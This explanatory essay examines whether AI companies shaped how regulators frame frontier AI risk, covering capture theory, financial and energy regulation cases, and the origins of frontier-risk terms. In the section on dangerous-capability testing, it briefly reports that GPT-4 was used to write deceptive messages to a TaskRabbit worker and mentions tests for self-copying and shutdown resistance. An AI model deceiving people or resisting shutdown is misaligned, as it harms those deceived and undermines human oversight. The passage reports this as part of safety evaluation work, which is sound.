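# Developers' Framing of Frontier Risk and the Cultural Capture of AI Regulators

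## What is the claim that developers shaped how regulators see AI risk?

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies. Since 2023, many governments have organised part of their AI oversight around this category. They ask which models belong to it, what dangerous things those models can do, and whether anyone tested them before release. AI companies and people close to them helped develop this approach. Critics say that governments have therefore come to see AI risk as the companies do. Some call this regulatory capture, the political economy term for an industry shaping its own regulation to serve its interests.

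Critics have made this claim for about as long as the policy has existed. In October 2023, the UK government was preparing to host an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was taking part, wrote that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI", and that the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked him for a source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in a paper with a few co-authors from OpenAI and a majority from elsewhere. Nerlich (2023) recorded the exchange in *Frontier AI* and found uses of the phrase from as early as 2018.

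Stilgoe's post makes separate claims about where a term came from, who chose an agenda and whether certain dangers are real, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the rest. Later versions of the argument are similarly imprecise. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as overlooked AI risks, compares the way policymakers rank AI dangers to regulatory capture, but it also lists think tanks, NGOs and academics among the groups trying to influence the ranking.

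### Framing

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines framing as selecting some aspects of an issue and making them more noticeable in order to promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its causes, a moral judgement of whoever causes it, and a remedy. The aspects a speaker omits can matter as much as those they select.

Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 and offered two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Given this description, 72 percent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people dying, only 22 percent chose it.

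Another of his examples, closer to policy, is the debate among American elites before the 1991 Gulf War over whether to fight Iraq at once or try sanctions first. News coverage included facts that supported each side. Hardly anyone in that debate proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so negotiation had little chance of becoming policy, whatever its merits. Similarly, a government could hold a lively debate about how to test AI models without asking whether testing is the right response to AI risk.

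A framing can also become fixed in a single term. Entman noted that a speaker who avoids a widely accepted term risks sounding ignorant. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terminology, observes that "general-purpose AI" became a central term in the EU's AI Act, while "frontier AI" was central to the 2023 summit. But Entman also warned that a frame can be present in a text without affecting readers, so finding a company's phrase in a government document is weak evidence that officials think as the company does.

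### The vocabulary of frontier risk

The definition of frontier AI that the UK government adopted in 2023 follows *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft alongside academics and think-tank researchers. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines the term as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data, which others can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They chose "could" because they wanted duties to apply before anyone knew whether a given model was dangerous. Some co-authors preferred to define the frontier simply as development that aims at novel and broad capabilities. The definition that prevailed affects how AI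 is framed because it makes danger part of the term's meaning.

The term "frontier AI" has no settled meaning. Public comments on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) showed confusion between frontier AI, foundation models and artificial general intelligence. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term to agents and robots that run on frontier models, and declines to set a numerical boundary.

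A **compute threshold** is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. It is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will need before it starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it only as an initial way of finding the relevant models, because better data and algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computation.

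A **capability threshold** is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a chemical weapon needs tighter security and stricter limits on its answers.

**Pre-deployment evaluation** means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Anderljung and colleagues proposed basing the release decision on the results, with options ranging from unrestricted release to no release. They also recommended repeating the assessment after release, because users find new ways to draw out abilities that the earlier tests missed. Several governments now have an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Examples are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

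A **safety framework** is a document in which a developer publishes its capability thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic published the first in September 2023 after working on it with METR, an organisation that evaluates models. These frameworks began as voluntary policies. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) points out that they use capability as a stand-in for risk: once a model passes a certain level of ability, the developer presumes the risk is unacceptable unless protective measures are in place.

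Together these ideas form a frame in Entman's full sense. The problem is severe harm to the public. Its cause is a set of abilities that can appear unexpectedly in large models, be hard to control after release and spread quickly. The developer is responsible, and the remedy is safety standards, reports to a regulator, tests before release and perhaps a licence. Lawyers would call these model-level rules because the duties apply to a model and its developer however the model is used.

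### Other ways to assign responsibility

Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for harm already done. It requires less foresight from the state than regulation does, because a court can look at what happened. It also gives companies a financial reason to avoid causing harm. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier regulation only for harms so serious that remedies afterward would be insufficient. Their argument for regulation is strong for a pandemic but much weaker for bad medical advice from a chatbot.

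Use-based rules apply to a particular application, such as hiring or credit scoring, regardless of the model it runs on. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, argues for matching rules to particular harms. It sees little reason to regulate a chatbot that talks to children the same way as an algorithm that sets grocery prices, even though both can be called AI.

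Structural remedies change who owns or controls the industry, through merger control, the separation of businesses or public provision. Their premise is that some harms come from the concentration of AI in a few firms and would remain even if those firms behaved better.

A government can adopt all of these remedies alongside frontier rules. Anderljung and colleagues called frontier regulation one part of a broader portfolio that should also include powers against abuses of market dominance. They did not ask governments to drop anything in their white paper, so a critic who says that the frontier framing displaced other remedies has to show this from how governments used their time and political attention.

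### What counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study based on expert interviews, defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This is narrower than casual use, in which "capture" often means little more than that an industry got close to its regulator. The definition excludes bad policies that officials arrive at by themselves, even if companies profit from them, and policies that companies pressed for but that serve the public.

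Influence alone cannot be enough to show capture, because people who regulate a technical field have to learn about it from someone. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, where companies hold much of the expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a looser definition of capture from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. By that standard, most regulated industries have captured their regulators, and the word "capture" no longer implies that anything went wrong.

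Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone alleging capture should give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be false, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to cause an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because the benefit may be a coincidence or a by-product of good regulation.

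An 1892 letter illustrates the gap between a plausible claim of capture and proof of it. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to push for abolishing the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the older such a commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

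Whether capture requires intent matters a good deal for AI. Suppose a company's researchers sincerely believe that their next model could help someone build a weapon, and they tell ministers so. They turn out to be wrong, and the resulting policy is poor but happens to suit the company. Wei and colleagues' definition could cover this case, but Carpenter and Moss would exclude it because nobody knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are the more common error.

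### The claim in four parts

The claim about frontier AI divides into four propositions:

1. The concepts came from industry, meaning AI companies and people close to them.
2. Officials adopted those concepts.
3. Officials did so through channels other than evidence and argument.
4. Better options were displaced, to the public's cost.

Documents can largely settle who produced the concepts and whether officials adopted them, but neither answer shows that the concepts are bad. Suppose aircraft manufacturers work out how cracks spread through a fuselage, devise a test for them and take it to the aviation authority, whose engineers check the reasoning and make the test compulsory. The first two propositions are true in this case, since the idea came from industry and officials adopted it. But the last two are false, since officials adopted the test because it works, and it makes passengers safer.

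Frontier AI might be a similar case. An official could read the arguments of Anderljung and colleagues, look for flaws and end up convinced. Putting duties on developers also has some independent theoretical support. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose technology and the specialists who adapt it to particular uses. In the model, weak safety standards that apply only to the specialists can leave the technology less safe than no regulation would, plausibly because the creator does less when the specialists must make up the difference. This result is theoretical and does not rest on evidence from real regulation. Well-chosen standards on both parties also work better in the model than standards on either alone, so the paper supports including developers in the rules but not leaving out the specialists.

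The proposition about channels makes the charge one of cultural capture, James Kwak's term for industry influence through shared identity, status and relationships. The older idea, material capture, works through officials' self-interest, such as money or future jobs. Persuasion by evidence is neither, although Wei and colleagues count ordinary advocacy among the routes to a captured outcome. Some influence falls between persuasion and cultural capture. For example, an official who has to organise a summit without technical staff may borrow the only worked-out vocabulary available. That official was not really persuaded, because there was nothing to compare it with, but friendship and prestige need not have played any part.

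Displacement, or crowding out, is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires judging what governments would otherwise have done and concluding that the public would have been better off. Even a policy that industry has distorted may be worth having. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced.

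### Rules that keep out rivals

Most people who speak of capture in AI are referring to the economist George Stigler's theory rather than to cultural capture. Stigler argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Established firms favour demanding rules, such as licences, because they can afford to comply and newcomers cannot. Critics of AI licensing have accused the largest developers of this. The worry is reasonable, and Anderljung and colleagues conceded that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers to entry in recent decades.

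The claim about framing could be true even if no company wanted to shut out a competitor, if frontier rules cost new entrants nothing, or if those rules were too weak to burden anyone. Anderljung and colleagues listed it as a separate danger. In their account, regulators need expertise from the technological frontier, private companies occupy much of that frontier, and rules informed by those companies may favor them.

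The two charges also need different evidence. Compliance costs and records of which firms lobbied for which clauses would help show that rules were meant as entry barriers. To support the charge about framing, a critic would look at what officials considered, whom they heard from and which remedies were never discussed. Carpenter and Moss thought cultural influence was better suited to loosening rules than to building barriers, since all firms in an industry can agree on wanting lower costs, while barriers help some of them and hurt others. Frontier regulation doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because developers helped design duties that fall on themselves. A critic therefore has to argue that liability, use-based rules or structural remedies would have cost developers more or protected the public better.

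## What is cultural capture, and what did financial regulation show about it?

James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, developed the theory of cultural capture to explain how American bank regulators behaved in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. He set it out in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter in a volume edited by Carpenter and Moss.

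### Why material capture explained the banks' success poorly

In those two decades, federal agencies gave financial firms much of what they asked for. The Federal Reserve let banks expand into the securities business. All four main banking agencies relaxed the capital requirements for structured products, which are securities made from pools of loans. While a Californian named Barbara Smiley was suing Citibank over credit card late fees, the regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business because the rules there were favourable. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

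This looks like capture, and the usual material incentives were present. Officials moved easily into the industry, and 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. But Kwak saw two problems with calling it capture. First, a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad, because a sensible policy can fail through bad luck. (He doubted that the crisis was a fluke, but accepted that it was possible in theory.) Second, many of the policies had plausible arguments behind them at the time. For example, freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might have made credit cheaper.

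Some conduct was harder to defend, such as the Office of Thrift Supervision letting the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection so that it looked healthier than it was. But Kwak thought it plausible that the officials behind most of the deregulation had sincerely accepted the case for free financial markets. He wanted to explain why they had accepted a contested theory that happened to suit the banks.

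Theories of regulation usually assume that officials act on either their material interests or a policy view they have consciously chosen. Kwak added that people also form beliefs for reasons unrelated to the merits, and that an industry can take advantage of this.

In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter described something similar, which he called "cognitive regulatory capture", when trying to explain the Federal Reserve's response to the growing panic. He meant that officials end up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they regulate. Engstrom (2013) credits Buiter with setting out the theory under that name. In a 2010 interview with staff of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, used "cognitive capture" to describe regulators' tendency to solve problems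 together with a bank instead of enforcing the existing rules.

Buiter's version of cultural capture is about what officials believe, and Turner's is about their behavior, which is easier to observe because enforcement leaves records. But a supervisor who cooperates with a bank is not necessarily captured, and might cooperate because it gets better results.

### Identity, status and relationships

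Kwak proposed three mechanisms. The first is identity, meaning that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group. In a typical experiment on this effect, researchers sort participants into groups at random or by a trivial attribute. In one such study, participants gave more money to members of their own group, and were more likely to reward them and less likely to punish them.

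Before 2010, protecting bank customers was not the main job of any federal agency, so few people became bank regulators to do it. Kwak thinks regulators therefore tended to see themselves as stewards of an efficient financial system, or simply to identify with bankers. He writes that when staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution in 2010, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they worked for the bank regulator.

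The second mechanism is status. In one experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but effectively at random. Participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The stars received higher offers. Other research suggests that people also copy the ideas of high-status people, especially on subjects that are hard to learn about alone. Finance had high status before the crisis. At its peak, the industry hired 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work, and several winners of the Nobel Prize in economics championed efficient markets and financial innovation.

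The third is relationships. A study of supermarkets found that a cashier's productivity depended on that of the cashiers immediately behind her, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared among cashiers whose shifts rarely overlapped. Kwak infers that cashiers cared about the opinions of people they would meet again. Regulators also meet some people far more often than others. Gary Gensler, who chaired the agency that oversees derivatives trading, estimated in early 2011 that more than 90 percent of its 475 meetings over the previous five months were with large institutions or corporations.

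The mechanisms often occur together but can occur separately. A regulator might dislike everything a bank's lawyer stands for and still find it awkward to rule against her because their children attend the same school.

These experiments are good evidence that group membership and status can affect behaviour without any rational reason. They are much weaker evidence about regulation, because their participants were dividing small sums or scanning groceries. None had to make a decision like how much capital a bank should hold, which colleagues and courts can review.

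### The conditions that favour it

If these are ordinary features of human behaviour, they should affect every regulator. Kwak named five conditions that make cultural capture more important:

- Regulators and industry representatives are very similar people.
- The industry has a notable social purpose with which regulators can identify.
- The industry has high social, cultural or intellectual status.
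- Regulators and the industry have many social connections.
- The issues are technically complex, and it is unclear how the benefits of each policy would be shared.

Finance met all five. For instance, its social purpose included wider home ownership, which both the Clinton and Bush administrations wanted. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who already want to protect the environment. Their idea of the job makes them somewhat resistant to influence from the companies they regulate.

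The conditions also help explain the timing of deregulation. Bankers and regulators had gone to the same schools and socialized together long before the 1990s, so those ties alone can't account for why deregulation went so far when it did. Kwak argues that new products such as complex derivatives left officials without precedents, while rising pay widened the gap in status between banks and agencies. He also allows for causes unrelated to cultural capture, since voters had elected presidents who appointed committed deregulators and think tanks had promoted the same ideas. He concludes only that cultural capture probably contributed to deregulation.

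Kwak told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the technology industry was a likely place for cultural capture because people see it as the future and its subjects are very technical. But he said technology companies often face powerful opponents, such as the telecoms companies that fought them over net neutrality. Subprime lending had no comparable opponent during the housing boom. For AI, then, a critic has to ask both how impressive the developers seemed and who was arguing against them.

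### The SEC and the banks' own models

A 2004 decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, shows how far the theory can explain a particular case. Securities firms must hold net capital, a cushion of assets they could sell quickly to cover losses. The SEC let the major investment banks calculate their net capital with their own internal models.

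The choice of model mattered because it affected how much a bank could borrow. If its model rated its holdings as safer, the bank needed less capital and could finance more of them with debt. A bank with $5 of capital for every $100 of assets becomes insolvent if those assets lose more than 5 percent of their value. With $3 of capital, a loss of more than 3 percent would do so.

In return, the banks gave the SEC new powers to oversee them. The bargain was reasonable in principle, because someone outside the bank needs to check a model when the bank profits from an optimistic answer. But the SEC hardly used these powers, according to Kwak, who cites a September 2008 report by the agency's inspector general. The banks still kept the flexibility that this supervision was supposed to make safe.

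The unused powers are more suspicious than the rule itself, because an official who believed in the bargain should have wanted both halves of it. But the SEC may have lacked the staff or skill to examine the models. Kwak lists the programme among the policies that gave the industry what it wanted, but does not trace it to friendships, prestige or group loyalty at the SEC. The programme is therefore an example of the outcome that cultural capture is meant to explain, without evidence that cultural capture caused it.

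### Value-at-risk and Rajan's warning

The status mechanism is a more plausible explanation for why regulators trusted banks' statistical models at all. Many banks measured their exposure using value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at 99 percent confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one day in a hundred. The figure doesn't show how much more it might lose on that day.

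The existing rules for setting capital requirements were a poor alternative to such models. Basel I, the international agreement on bank capital, treated all mortgages as exactly half as risky as all commercial loans, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had not been tested in practice, but famous economists supported them. Regulators who could not follow the mathematics still had to choose, and Kwak thinks the prestige of cutting-edge finance gave them an extra reason to choose the models. Basel II, which succeeded Basel I in 2004, let large banks rely much more on their own estimates of risk.

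It isn't clear that this was irrational. Kwak grants that academic endorsement may be a fair guide to whether a theory is correct, and it is sensible to prefer a promising theory to a discredited one. Ordinary lobbying is another possible explanation. *I just cannot get you out of my head* (2014), by Veltrop and de Haan of the Dutch central bank, cites earlier work which found that pressure from the financial sector made Basel II much weaker than its predecessor and favourable to large institutions.

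Regulators did hear dissent. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the global system less stable. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chair, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, strongly criticised him, and Federal Reserve policy did not change.

Kwak uses the episode to show that academic criticism alone won't overcome cultural capture. The episode partly fits his theory, because officials dismissed a warning that turned out to be right. But Rajan had the academic status that is supposed to make regulators listen, and he was speaking at their own conference. If status explains why they dismissed him, it must have been the status of the prevailing view. That is hard to distinguish from officials weighing one dissenter against a large body of expert opinion and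 reaching the wrong conclusion.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan tested the identity mechanism on working supervisors. They sent an anonymous survey to all staff responsible for financial supervision at the Dutch central bank, which supervises the financial health of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets, which supervises how firms behave. Their analysis covered 254 people, who had worked in finance for an average of 4.9 years before becoming supervisors.

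Respondents rated their agreement, from one to seven, with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". Identification with the sector averaged 3.2, below the midpoint of the scale, while identification with the supervisory profession averaged 4.5.

Supervisors who had spent longer in finance identified with the sector more, but the link was modest. A difference of one standard deviation in prior experience, or about six years, went with a difference of 0.18 standard deviations in identification (standardised β = .18). Years in finance accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in identification.

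Stronger identification was in turn associated with lower task performance (coefficient −.17). Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of about −.03, which is the part of the relationship between a career in finance and performance that identification accounts for. Veltrop and de Haan report a 95 percent confidence interval of −.07 to −.02, though their results table gives the upper end as −.01. Both intervals exclude zero, but the effect is small.

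A strong professional identity appeared to protect against this effect. The indirect effect was −.07 among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession, and −.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among those who identified strongly. Feeling part of the financial world did no detectable harm to supervisors' work as long as they also felt strongly that they were supervisors. This matches Kwak's point about environmental regulators and suggests that hiring from industry is less of a problem in an agency with a strong identity.

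The study has serious limits as a test of capture. It is one survey at one time in one country, so it cannot establish that identification caused the difference in performance. Respondents also rated their own performance, because anonymity ruled out using their managers' ratings. Veltrop and de Haan asked them how their boss would rate them. The answers averaged 6.06 out of 7 and correlated at only .17 with the formal evaluations that respondents reported.

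More importantly, the survey did not measure leniency. The performance questions covered things such as whether someone adequately completes assigned duties. A supervisor could score well or badly on these whether they were lenient or tough with banks. Veltrop and de Haan write that former industry employees are more lenient toward the sector, but their data do not show this.

The link with performance also depends on statistical adjustment. The simple correlation between identifying with finance and job performance was −.05, close to zero. The negative relationship is clearer when the analysis controls for how strongly supervisors identified with their own profession, along with other factors. This adjustment is legitimate because supervisors who identified with finance also tended to identify with their profession, which was associated with better performance. But relying on it makes the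 result more fragile than the headline finding suggests.

The study's result on time at the agency bears more directly on what Buiter meant by osmosis. If contact with an industry changes officials' loyalties, they should identify with it more the longer they supervise it. In the regression they did, slightly, with a coefficient of .14, but Veltrop and de Haan say in their discussion that time at the agency made no difference.

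### When the influence happened

Another difficulty for Kwak's theory is that regulators often deal with several groups whose representatives have similar backgrounds. Shared schools and friendships then can't show which group influenced the regulators. In *Who captures whom?*, Rilinger (2023) argues that researchers should first work out what kind of mistake the regulator made, because different mistakes take different lengths of time to develop.

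His case is California's electricity market. The state opened it to competition in 1998, and by 2000 sellers were holding back supply to push prices up. Economists later attributed at least 59 percent of that summer's price increases to this market power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which was responsible for preventing it, insisted until early 2001 that a supply shortage was the cause, the same explanation that energy sellers such as Enron were giving.

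Rilinger used three archives and 36 interviews to find out why. The case for material capture was weak. Enron had vetted and recommended three FERC chairs, but investigators found no evidence that the company had bought favourable treatment, and FERC imposed price caps that Enron opposed. The commissioners were also risking their own careers by letting the crisis grow.

The next possibility, which Rilinger calls an information problem, was that regulators would recognise the misconduct if someone showed them the evidence. But California's market monitors had sent FERC two reports in 1998 that traced price spikes to market power and included the data. A member of one monitoring unit also went to Washington at least twice to explain the problem, without success.

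Rilinger concludes that FERC's worldview kept it from understanding the evidence it received. The commissioners thought of electricity markets as physical marketplaces, an idea embedded in a legal doctrine called the contract path, which treats power as if it travelled along an agreed route from seller to buyer. Utilities had introduced the doctrine to FERC in the 1980s. In 2000, those same utilities were buying power in the new markets, and the price spikes drove some of them into bankruptcy.

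So FERC's mistake benefited sellers who had not caused it and hurt the utilities that had. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because nobody intended the result. But it shows that, many years before an important decision, an industry can shape what regulators will be able to see when they make it. For AI, the period when officials first learned what a frontier model was may deserve more attention than later lobbying over particular clauses.

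However, Rilinger's standard of proof for capture is fairly low. He asks researchers to show that the regulator misunderstood something and that the misunderstanding came from dealings with the industry. An official who listens to a reasonable argument from a company, checks it and is honestly mistaken would meet both conditions and so count as captured.

### The problem of proof

Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined a regulator's actions, because people always have several reasons for a belief and the influences he describes work best when the belief is also plausible on its merits. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post announcing the chapter, he wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Laboratory experiments can separate the two by randomly assigning status or group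 membership, but nobody can do that with bank regulators.

He replies that ignoring the problem would also be a mistake, because industries have every reason to cultivate this kind of influence. If governments guard only against material self-interest, they will protect the process from bribery but not from other forms of influence. This is a good argument for precautions such as appointing official devil's advocates inside agencies, which could be worthwhile even if nobody can say which past decisions they would have changed. But it doesn't help show that a particular agency was captured.

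Documents occasionally provide some evidence of motive. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, again conceded that cultural capture is hard to prove, but presented what he called a smoking gun. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives at Goldman Sachs over the ABACUS mortgage deal, and colleagues opposed him. In an email, the head of the team investigating such deals described the kind of people the SEC charges as "good people who have done one bad thing". In another email, Kidney warned against adopting the thinking of the people who had sponsored the deals.

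The emails are better evidence of cultural capture than anything about the SEC's capital rule, because they record how officials felt about the people they were investigating. But they don't establish why the SEC held back. Kwak acknowledges that the SEC might have lost the broader case, and says he could not judge.

Research since then has produced more definitions than tests. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms, and offers 33 behavioural indicators for future research. People who allege capture may also have their own reasons for doing so. Drawing on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, Yackee (2022) argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* that the losers in a policy dispute often apply the label differently from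 the winners.

Even where cultural capture is real, preventing it may leave regulators less informed. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models capture as a shift in a regulator's preferences that an industry can bring about through efforts to influence the regulator. Some of that effort also produces information that improves regulation. In the model, the chance to sway the regulator can lead the industry to supply more information.

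## Who invented the vocabulary of frontier risk?

The claim that the concepts came from industry is the easiest of the four propositions to check, because nearly all the founding documents appeared between May and November 2023, and most of them list their authors' employers or the sources of their ideas. The origins differ from concept to concept.

### The category of frontier AI

People were occasionally using the phrase "frontier AI" by 2018, so no company coined it in 2023. Several groups tried to define it that year, but their definitions differed.

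In May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues loosely defined a frontier model in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* as one that came close to or exceeded the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that also differed from other models in its scale, design or mix of abilities. They thought such models were uniquely risky, because more capable models can do harm in more ways and researchers understand new models less well. Because they left risk out of the definition, a reader could accept the category and still dispute how risky it was. In July, Anderljung and colleagues left less room for that disagreement by making the possibility of severe danger part of the definition.

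Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, from their definition of frontier AI. One of their footnotes describes a drug-discovery system that other researchers had used to search for toxic molecules. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that might be even deadlier. The system falls outside the definition because it does only one kind of task. They reasoned that somebody who builds a narrow tool for a harmful purpose is easier to hold liable, and that existing law should already cover such cases. They also avoided the term "general-purpose AI", which EU legislators were using, because they meant a narrower class of more advanced systems.

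These choices produced a category that only a few large companies could belong to. A critic could say that developers had defined it around themselves. But the category was meant to impose duties on the companies in it, so this would have been a strange way for developers to serve their own interests unless they expected the duties to be light or to replace heavier ones.

The companies used yet another definition. Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced their new industry body in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. They defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this definition excludes every model already on the market, yet the body admitted only organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models.

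In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum later defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely available for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it made the definition broad so that more organisations could contribute to its work. It runs on membership fees and says it does not lobby.

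Neither of the Forum's definitions requires a model to be dangerous, and neither did the UK government's definition for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It covered highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This is much closer to the Forum's launch statement than to the wording of Anderljung and colleagues. The resemblance fits the simplest account, that companies wrote a definition and officials copied it, but doesn't prove it. The officials also improved on the Forum's wording by including models already on the market.

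In *The Harms of Terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued that people who promote the idea that AI is an existential risk had spread the term "frontier AI" through the UK government's taskforce and summit. She argued that the term feeds hype and draws attention away from the harm AI already does. She also objected to the colonial associations of "frontier".

Her point about hype is a good one, because a company that calls its product frontier AI is advertising it as well as warning people about it. Few industries have such a flattering regulatory category. Her point about attention is a factual claim about what governments later did, and examining the word alone cannot settle it. The colonial associations are real, but it is hard to see how they would have changed any official's decision.

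The best reply to Helfrich is that governments need a term for the most capable current models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends "frontier AI" but warns that AI governance should not deal only with those models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds two practical reasons for having the category. Few firms build such models, so governments could oversee them without a huge increase in staff and expertise, and society is likely to be least prepared for what appears at the frontier.

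This argument strongly supports having a category, but it gives weaker support for the word, since a government could accept all of it and still choose a plainer name for the models. It might want to, because *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* finds that the choice of terms can affect policy agendas and even how well laws can be enforced.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues also wrote the most influential early case for pre-deployment evaluation. They proposed testing whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities or helping someone build a weapon. They also proposed testing whether it was inclined to, for example by resisting being shut down. Developers would run the tests before, during and after training, and use the results to decide whether to continue, release the model or delay.

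Most of the 21 authors worked for AI companies: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight included Yoshua Bengio, a leading academic researcher in machine learning, and Paul Christiano of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Judging by authorship alone, the case for an industry origin is stronger for this concept than for the others.

But the practice was older than the paper. Researchers already tested models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and Shevlane and colleagues described their proposal as an extension of that toolbox. A team at Christiano's nonprofit, ARC Evals (now METR), had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether they could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. While testing GPT-4, the team used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring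 people to do odd jobs. The nonprofit depended on the companies for access to the models, however.

The underlying idea also came from outside AI. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars all rely on tools for assessing the risks of new products. The comparison is reasonable, but a drug company runs its own trials and a regulator then decides whether the results are good enough, whereas Shevlane and colleagues left most decisions with the developer at first. They did not want to keep the state out, though. They suggested a compulsory minimum period for testing, compulsory outside audits and, "in mature governance regimes", approval from an auditor or regulator before a risky training run.

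The paper's scope matters more to the charge about framing than its list of authors does. Shevlane and colleagues set aside what they called structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. They also set aside the risk that a model would do an important job badly. They gave honest reasons. Testing a model in isolation reveals little about the first kind of risk, and existing tests already dealt with the second. But a government that took its list of AI risks from this paper would be using a list that researchers had drawn up to suit a particular tool.

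They also advised frontier developers to "educate policymakers" and join discussions about standards, so that governments would be better able to write any rules they eventually needed. Someone had to educate policymakers, and few people outside the companies had worked with the most advanced models. But a theory of cultural capture gives officials reason to be careful about relying on developers in this way.

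### Licences and thresholds

The best-known early call for a compulsory threshold came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a critical 2026 blog post on techtrenches.dev, quotes him as saying that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for AI models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities".

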